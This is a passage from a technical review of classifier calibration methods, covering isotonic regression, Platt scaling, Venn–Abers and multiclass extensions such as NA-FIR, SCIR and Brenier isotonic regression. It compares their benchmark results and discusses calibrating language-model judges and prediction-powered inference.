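Centered isotonic regression, which replaces the flat steps with sloping lines, beat the standard version on both tabular benchmarks. Berta and colleagues take this as evidence that smoothness matters. But on the images, the standard version had the higher average, 3.02 against 2.60.

Binning has the best ECE in the last column and the worst squared error. ECE does not count increases in refinement error, and a method can score well on it more easily when it outputs only a few values, each backed by many examples. Isotonic regression shows a milder form of the same pattern. It improved ECE twice as much as quadratic scaling did, but improved squared error less.

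Isotonic regression did much worse under log loss. It raised the average log loss by 0.16 on the common tabular models, while quadratic scaling lowered it by 0.013, and it also raised log loss on the other two benchmarks. Centered isotonic regression did no better, since it too can output exactly 0 or 1. Venn–Abers also builds on isotonic regression but avoids these extremes, and it lowered log loss on all three benchmarks.

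In a further experiment, Berta and colleagues used CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, as a calibration map. It performed better when they limited the depth of the trees or forced the map to be non-decreasing, and best when they did both. Isotonic regression's central assumption is that the map is non-decreasing, so the experiment suggests that its weakness is more likely the roughness of its fit than this assumption.

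### When calibration costs training data

*CalArena* compares calibration maps for models that are already trained and have spare labelled data. In practice, the calibration examples often come out of the training set, which leaves less data for training the classifier. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) included this effect in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, where they trained 21 classifiers on 30 binary tabular datasets with five-fold cross-validation. For each calibrated version, they set aside part of the training folds to fit the calibration map and trained the classifier on the rest. They trained the uncalibrated version on all of the training folds.

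Isotonic regression cut squared error by 3.74% on average, nearly as much as beta calibration (3.91%) and Venn–Abers (4.14%). But it improved only 52.5% of cases, and it raised log loss slightly on average. Venn–Abers lowered log loss by 14.17%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.75%. Platt scaling helped in 49.8% of cases, so its average gain came from large improvements in some of them.

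The effect of calibration differed greatly between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Calibration generally improved the log loss of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method, and worsened that of CatBoost. The strongest uncalibrated models, including CatBoost and the pre-trained network TabICL, ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. TabPFN, another pre-trained network, was an exception and did better with beta calibration.

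Manokhin and Grønhaug note that they cannot separate the effect of the map from that of the smaller training set. Platt scaling normally leaves AUC unchanged, yet the average AUC fell slightly after Platt scaling, so most of that loss must come from training on fewer examples. Their results therefore do not contradict the gains in *CalArena* on newer tabular models. A map can improve a fixed model and still not be worth using if holding out data to fit it makes the model weaker. Cross-fitting reduces this loss in model quality.

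### Why the studies disagree

Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, propose a procedure for choosing between isotonic regression and Platt scaling. With fewer than 500 calibration examples, the procedure uses Platt scaling. With 500 or more, it uses isotonic regression if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the scores are normally distributed. If the test does not reject that hypothesis, it uses the method with the lower ECE in cross-validation.

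Both later steps favour isotonic regression. Platt scaling is exact when the scores are normal within each class, but the pooled scores are then a mixture that is usually not normal. With a few thousand examples, the test will therefore often reject normality when the sigmoid is right. The final step relies on ECE, which favours maps with few values, as the *CalArena* results show. The 500-example rule, however, limits how often the procedure can choose isotonic regression. Sinaga and Nair use a fifth of each of their five real datasets for calibration. Four of these provide about 40 to 200 calibration examples, so only the census income data, with almost 10,000, are large enough.

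The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement in other comparisons too. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiments with random forests, Venn–Abers was in the best group of methods by ECE but not by squared error. When Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked their uncalibrated classifiers by a related index of calibration, a baseline that predicts the base rate for every case ranked first.

The ranking of calibration methods also depends on the base model. When the model is badly distorted, almost any map helps. On the badly distorted image classifiers in *CalArena*, isotonic regression achieved 89% of the gain from Platt scaling on log-odds. When the model is already good, the map's estimation error determines the ranking, which favours parametric maps. The published *CalArena* averages pool small and large calibration sets, so they do not show how large a set isotonic regression would need to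 match parametric maps.

Platt scaling also varies between studies. Isotonic regression reduced squared error more than Platt scaling did in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, but less in *CalArena* when the sigmoid took log-odds. When the sigmoid took probabilities instead, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling in all three *CalArena* benchmarks. A comparison is therefore hard to interpret if it does not state the sigmoid's input.

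### Language-model judges

Developers often use a language model to grade the answers of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. The grading model's scores may rank the answers well and still be too high or too low. Correcting them is a calibration problem in which human ratings serve as the labels.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, tested this on written critiques of artworks. Among eight candidate judges, the average score ranged from 3.42 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging two judges with such different scales gave unreliable results, so they chose one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and fitted a map from its score S to the ratings of human experts:

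1 + 4f(aS + b)

Yu and colleagues fitted a and b on 295 critiques and tested the map on 155 others. The average absolute difference from the human rating fell from 0.454 to 0.446, or 1.7%. The gain was small partly because the experts agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the difference is noise that no map can remove. The judge's resolution also matters. In a simulation where the judge gave only whole-number scores from 0 to 5, the error after calibration rose to 0.487, an increase larger than the reduction the map had achieved.

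The formula also has the same flaw as Platt scaling applied to probabilities. S already lies between 1 and 5, and no values of a and b leave every score unchanged. With a = 1 and b = −3, scores near 3 hardly move, but a 5 becomes 4.52 and a 1 becomes 1.48. Rescaling S to between 0 and 1 and then converting it to log-odds would avoid this. Isotonic regression would avoid it too, but there are only 295 examples, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it needed about 1,000 to match a sigmoid.

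Using a single map for all critiques can also hurt some groups. Calibration made the scores about 6% worse for Islamic and Indian art. This estimate is rough because the test set contained only 18 critiques of Islamic art, but it fits the earlier point that a calibration map reflects the mix of labeled cases used to fit it.

### Estimating an average from few labels

An evaluator often needs only an average, such as the share of a system's answers that are correct. Prediction-powered inference estimates this average by combining a few human labels with a judge's scores on many more answers. Suppose n answers have both a human label y and a score g, and N further answers have only a score. The evaluator averages g over all n + N answers, then adds the average of y − g over the n labelled ones. This correction removes any bias in the judge's scores, so the estimate is right on average for any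 fixed scores, even useless ones.

Bad scores do make the estimate less precise. With ρ = n / (n + N), a little algebra gives its variance:

[ρ Var(y) + (1 − ρ) Var(y − g)] / n

The variance of y − g is the squared error of the scores, apart from any constant bias. Recalibrating the judge to lower this error therefore makes the estimate more precise, even if the ranking of the answers stays the same.

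For example, suppose a system answers 10,000 questions and people check 200 of the answers. Half the answers have a 0.2 chance of being correct, and the judge scores them 0.45. The other half have a 0.8 chance, and the judge scores them 0.55. The judge ranks the two groups in the right order, but its scores are much closer together than the true probabilities.

| Estimate of the share correct | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
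|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.035 | 200 |
| With raw judge scores | 0.033 | 224 |
| With calibrated judge scores | 0.028 | 309 |

van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose fitting isotonic regression to the labelled sample and using the fitted values as g. The fitted values equal the labels on average over the labelled answers, so the correction step disappears and the estimate is simply the average calibrated score. They prove that no other non-decreasing transformation of the score gives a smaller variance when the labelled sample is large. In their simulations and real-data experiments, the calibrated estimators often beat ordinary prediction-powered inference and did at least about as well as its main rivals.

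A straight-line map would do equally well in the example, since there are only two scores. Van der Laan and van der Laan show that linear calibration is equivalent, for large samples, to PPI++, an existing method that rescales the judge's scores. Isotonic regression does better than linear calibration when the true curve bends. Its noise also matters less here than in ordinary calibration, because errors in neighbouring blocks partly cancel in the average, whereas each error can affect a bank's decision on an individual loan. But the guarantee is for large samples. With a few dozen labels, the fit follows them too closely, so the estimated standard error is likely to be too small.

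### Choosing a map

Typical gains from calibration are too small for a comparison on held-out data to settle the choice of method unless the test set is large. Suppose a map moves every prediction by 0.05 to the true probability. The squared error falls by 0.0025, the same as the best average gain on the newer tabular models in *CalArena*. The difference in loss on a single example has a standard deviation of up to 0.05, so it can take about 1,600 test examples for the gain to exceed two standard errors. With fewer, evidence from other datasets is often a better guide.

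| Situation | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tabular model, and calibration data would have to come out of the training set | No calibration, or cross-fitting | CatBoost and TabICL ranked ahead of their calibrated versions in log loss (Manokhin and Grønhaug) |
| Over-confident image classifier | Platt scaling on log-odds | Highest win rate on images, above 80% (Berta and colleagues) |
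| Tabular model with spare validation data | Quadratic scaling or beta calibration | Win rates above 70% on newer models (Berta and colleagues) |
| Good ranking, but a true curve that no sigmoid fits, and thousands of labels | Isotonic regression | 27% lower squared error on the GCAT documents (Menon and colleagues) |
| No trusted curve shape, and log loss matters | Venn–Abers | Log loss fell by 14.17%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly (Manokhin and Grønhaug) |
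| Average outcome estimated from a few labels and many scores | Isotonic regression | Smallest large-sample variance of any non-decreasing map (van der Laan and van der Laan) |

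## Calibrating more than two classes

A classifier with three or more classes gives each input a vector of probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. Isotonic regression has to sort inputs by score from lowest to highest, but these vectors have no such order. With two classes, the probability of one class determines the other, so a single number ranks every input. With three, the vector (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has higher probabilities than (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) for classes 1 and 2 but a lower one for class 3. Each extension of isotonic regression uses a different condition in place of the order.

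Calibration has several meanings when there are more than two classes. Under full calibration, among inputs with the predicted vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% belong to class 1, 30% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. Class-wise calibration requires only that each class's probability is right on average, whatever the other entries are. Top-class calibration applies only to the largest entry.

The weaker forms of calibration can hold even when every predicted probability vector is wrong. Suppose a model outputs the six orderings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 equally often, and its 0.3 predictions are always correct. For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the true probability is 0.55 where the model predicts 0.6 and 0.15 where it predicts 0.1. For the other three orderings, the true probabilities are 0.65 and 0.05. Each class gets 0.6 in one ordering from each group, so the errors average to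 zero, and the same is true for 0.1.

### One map per class

The usual method is one-versus-rest calibration, which Zadrozny and Elkan proposed in 2002. For each class k, it fits an ordinary binary map g_k to that class's predicted probability, with label 1 for the class and 0 for all others. The outputs rarely add up to 1, so a last step divides each by their sum:

g_k(p_k) / (g₁(p₁) + … + g_K(p_K))

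The following example has two equally common inputs, A and B, and unlimited calibration data.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| True probabilities | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 |
| After the three maps | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 (sum 0.90) | 0.70, 0.35, 0.05 (sum 1.10) |
| After rescaling | 0.778, 0.111, 0.111 | 0.636, 0.318, 0.045 |

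Before rescaling, each map is calibrated. The map for class 1 gives 0.70 to both inputs, and 70% of them belong to class 1. After rescaling, 80% of the inputs scored 0.778 belong to class 1, as do 60% of those scored 0.636. Classes 2 and 3 lose their calibration too, and the prediction for B, which was correct at the start, is now wrong.

Rescaling can also move the probabilities closer to the truth. Here it lowers the average squared distance, summed over the three classes, from 0.010 to 0.0015. The sums of 0.90 and 1.10 distinguish A from B, which the map for class 1 cannot do. But dividing by the sum determines the size of this correction, which is never fitted to the labels.

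Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, trace the problem to category independence, the assumption that a class's own entry in the vector contains all the information about that class. If this held, the maps would return the true probabilities, which add up to 1 without rescaling. The assumption fails for class 1 in the example, where a score of 0.60 corresponds to a true probability of 0.80 in some cases and 0.60 in others.

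One-versus-rest calibration also leaves few positive examples for fitting each class's map. In tests on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, there were 12,500 calibration images, so each map had about 12 positive examples. With so few, a new image is much more likely to get a probability of 0 for its true class, which makes the log loss infinite.

### Fitting the map with the rescaling included

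Fitting one map for all classes is a simple way to reduce the data needed. Flattened isotonic regression (FIR) treats every entry of every score vector as a separate binary example, so 1,000 inputs with 10 classes give 10,000 examples. The shared map never reverses the order of the classes within a vector. Its outputs still need rescaling, and in the example it gives the same result as one-versus-rest calibration.

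Arad and Rosset's first method, NA-FIR (normalization-aware FIR), also fits one non-decreasing function g, but it minimises the log loss of the rescaled output:

−log( g(p_y) / (g(p₁) + … + g(p_K)) ), averaged over the calibration set, where y is the true class

Only the ratios between values of g matter. In the example, the best g leaves 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 unchanged and lowers 0.20 to 0.075. Input A then gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 for class 1 and 0.10 for each of the other classes, and the prediction for B remains correct.

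The rescaled loss is no longer convex, so PAV cannot minimise it. NA-FIR instead starts from the blocks that PAV finds for FIR and splits the largest ones. It then repeatedly moves the value of a random block up or down by a small step, as long as the values stay in order. It keeps every step that raises the likelihood and occasionally one that lowers it, to escape local optima. A shared map also assumes that the model makes the same kind of error on every class. If a model is over-confident about cats and under-confident about dogs, NA-FIR cannot correct both.

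Their second method, SCIR (sorted cumulative isotonic regression), sorts the entries of each vector from largest to smallest and calibrates the running totals. For a vector with entries 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The fitted value for 0.7 estimates the chance that the true class is among the top two. The class with 0.2 gets the fitted value for 0.9 minus the one for 0.7. SCIR doesn't let the fitted value fall when either the total or the number of classes in it rises, so these differences are never negative. They always add up to 1.

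In the example, SCIR gives A the vector (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), breaking the tie between classes 2 and 3 arbitrarily, and gives B (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The top class is perfectly calibrated at 70%, but both vectors are wrong. The same pattern appears in Arad and Rosset's experiments with 75 models on four image and three text datasets. The table shows two models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One is DenseNet-121, an older, badly over-confident network, and the other is a newer image transformer.

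| Method | Top-class ECE, DenseNet | Log loss, DenseNet | Top-class ECE, transformer | Log loss, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 21.0% | 2.06 | 3.3% | 0.421 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic | 8.0% | 1.72 | 3.3% | 1.363 |
| FIR | 7.6% | 1.19 | 1.3% | 0.412 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.1% | 1.19 | 1.1% | 0.411 |
| NA-FIR | 4.9% | 1.11 | 0.8% | 0.412 |
| SCIR | 1.6% | 1.20 | 0.9% | 0.470 |

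SCIR has by far the lowest top-class ECE on DenseNet, but it makes the transformer's log loss worse than no calibration. Arad and Rosset attribute this to probabilities close to zero, which arise when neighbouring running totals get nearly the same fitted value. NA-FIR clearly improves DenseNet. On the transformer, its top-class ECE is slightly lower than temperature scaling's, but its log loss is no better.

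NA-FIR had the best average rank by log loss on five of the seven datasets, and on ImageNet it ranked first for all eight models. Temperature scaling ranked best on Food-101. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of classes, ranked best on Yelp reviews, with five possible star ratings and 12,500 calibration examples. One-versus-rest isotonic regression also beat NA-FIR on Yelp by squared error. With about 2,500 examples per class, separate maps can correct errors that differ between classes. The new methods are slower. Temperature scaling took seconds on every dataset, whereas on ImageNet NA-FIR took about 15 minutes and SCIR about two hours.

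### Preserving the ROC surface

Berta and colleagues (2024) proved that binary isotonic regression turns the ROC curve into its convex hull, and they extended the idea to K classes in the same paper. Their threshold γ is a vector with one entry per class, and the entries add up to 1. They assign an input to the class with the largest p_k − γ_k. If the entries are equal, this is the class with the largest p_k, and raising one entry makes that class harder to choose. For each threshold, the fractions of each class's examples that are classified correctly form one point, and the points for all thresholds form the ROC surface.

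ROC monotony replaces the "non-decreasing" condition. Any split of the data that a threshold can make on the calibrated vectors must also be possible with some threshold on the original vectors. The algorithm starts with a single region containing all the examples and repeatedly splits regions into K parts at thresholds chosen from a grid. It rejects any split that breaks ROC monotony and stops when no allowed split remains. Each region's value is the vector of class frequencies of its own examples, slightly smoothed to avoid zeros, so the fit is fully calibrated on the calibration set apart from the smoothing. With two classes, the procedure reduces to isotonic regression.

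In the example, the threshold (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) assigns A to class 1 and B to class 2. Splitting there gives both inputs their true probabilities. However, the result fails the strict condition, because the threshold (0.5, 0.6, −0.1) assigns A to class 1 and B to class 3 on the calibrated vectors, and no threshold does so on the original vectors. Berta and colleagues found that the strict condition generally rules out every split, so they check it only at the thresholds the algorithm uses.

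The experiments tested the method on logistic regressions for three and four classes of Covertype, a standard tabular dataset. Unrestricted splitting overfitted the calibration set as the number of regions grew. The ROC condition stopped the splitting at about the point where test log loss was lowest. Computation grows quickly with the number of classes K, because a grid with 10 points per axis has on the order of 10^K points.

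### The gradient of a convex function

In one dimension, a function is non-decreasing exactly when it is the derivative of a convex function, so the matching loss of an increasing link is convex. *Brenier Isotonic Regression* (Bao, Eshraghi and Wang, 2026) extends this condition to vectors by requiring the calibration map to be the gradient of a convex function. The softmax, the multiclass version of the logistic sigmoid, meets this requirement. It turns scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)), which are the partial derivatives of the convex function log(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)). The softmax would not meet a requirement that every output rise with every input, because raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others.

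For two inputs with predictions p and p′ and calibrated vectors r and r′, the requirement implies

(p₁ − p′₁)(r₁ − r′₁) + … + (p_K − p′_K)(r_K − r′_K) ≥ 0

Between A and B, the predictions differ by (0, −0.15, 0.15) and the true probabilities by (0.20, −0.25, 0.05). The products add up to 0.045, so the true probabilities satisfy the condition. The condition lets class 1 have different values at A and B even though its predicted probability is 0.60 at both, which no one-versus-rest map can do. For larger sets of inputs, a similar inequality must hold around every cycle of inputs, a property called cyclic monotonicity.

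Checking every cycle would take far too long, so Bao and colleagues use optimal transport, which matches two sets of points to minimize a total, such as the sum of squared distances between partners. A matching that minimizes this sum is always cyclically monotone, because otherwise swapping partners would reduce it. Their algorithm keeps a small number of output vectors, such as 15 or 50. It matches the inputs to these vectors, then moves the vectors to reduce the squared error between them and the labels of their matched inputs. In one dimension, the exact problem has the same solution as PAV. With more classes, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

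The experiments calibrated a small neural network and a linear support vector machine on six datasets with 214 to 1,728 examples and three to six classes. The calibration error in the table is the sum of the absolute gaps over all classes.

| Method | Error, network on balance-scale | Accuracy | Error, support vector machine on vehicle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.244 | 92.8% | 0.553 | 76.5% |
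| One-versus-rest isotonic | 0.139 | 96.8% | 0.456 | 76.5% |
| Multiclass ROC method | 0.068 | 96.0% | 0.009 | 25.9% |
| Brenier, 15 output vectors | 0.061 | 96.5% | 0.308 | 74.9% |

On the vehicle data, the ROC method had a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.009, but its accuracy of 25.9% was close to guessing among four classes. The fit probably gave almost every input the overall class frequencies. Bao and colleagues reimplemented the method with a coarse grid, which may have contributed to this result. Their error measure also favours their own method. The vehicle test set has only about 170 examples, and random variation in such a small sample inflates the measured error most for methods that output many different vectors. Brenier isotonic regression was faster with many classes, taking 28 seconds on a ten-class dataset where the ROC method took 54 minutes.

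The fitted map is also a multiclass link, so it can replace the softmax during training. Like Isotron, the paper's training algorithm alternates between updating the weights and refitting the link. It had lower calibration error than logistic regression on all four datasets tested, but higher accuracy on only two. LegendreTron, the earlier method for learning a multiclass link, was more accurate on three of the four. For now, the paper recommends its method only for recalibration.

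### Few classes and many in *CalArena*

In the multiclass part of *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues use the same measure as in the binary part to compare one-versus-rest versions of eight binary methods with maps designed for many classes. The most flexible of these maps, matrix scaling, applies the softmax to Wz + b, where z is the vector of log-probabilities. For K classes, the matrix W and the vector b have K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues designed, uses the full matrix but penalises the diagonal of W, its other entries and the intercepts b separately, with penalties that depend on the number of examples and classes. Structured vector scaling does the same for vector scaling.

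The table gives the average improvement in squared error, multiplied by 100. A dash means that the method was too slow to run.

| Method | Common tabular | Newer tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | – |
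| One-versus-rest splines | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | – |
| One-versus-rest Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.52 | 0.11 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |

One-versus-rest methods are competitive when there are few classes. On the newer tabular models, whose datasets mostly have few classes, splines did as well as structured matrix scaling, though calibration hardly helped those models. On the common tabular datasets with three classes, splines beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. The results shifted toward structured matrix scaling when Berta and colleagues included datasets with four, five and six classes. On the images, structured matrix scaling beat about 95% of its competitors. Plain matrix scaling, which has the same number of parameters, overfitted so badly that it was worse than no calibration.

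On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Platt scaling was the only one-versus-rest method that improved the models. Isotonic regression raised the average log loss by 4.6 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The best result, 0.42, came from a weighted average of the original prediction, its temperature-scaled version and equal probabilities for all classes.

*CalArena* includes none of the newer isotonic methods. Berta and colleagues found no public code for NA-FIR and SCIR, and the ROC and Brenier methods were too slow for many classes. Arad and Rosset's tests included plain matrix scaling but not structured matrix scaling. NA-FIR beat temperature scaling on all eight of their ImageNet models, and temperature scaling was among the three best methods on ImageNet in *CalArena*. NA-FIR is therefore the most promising isotonic method for a large number of classes.
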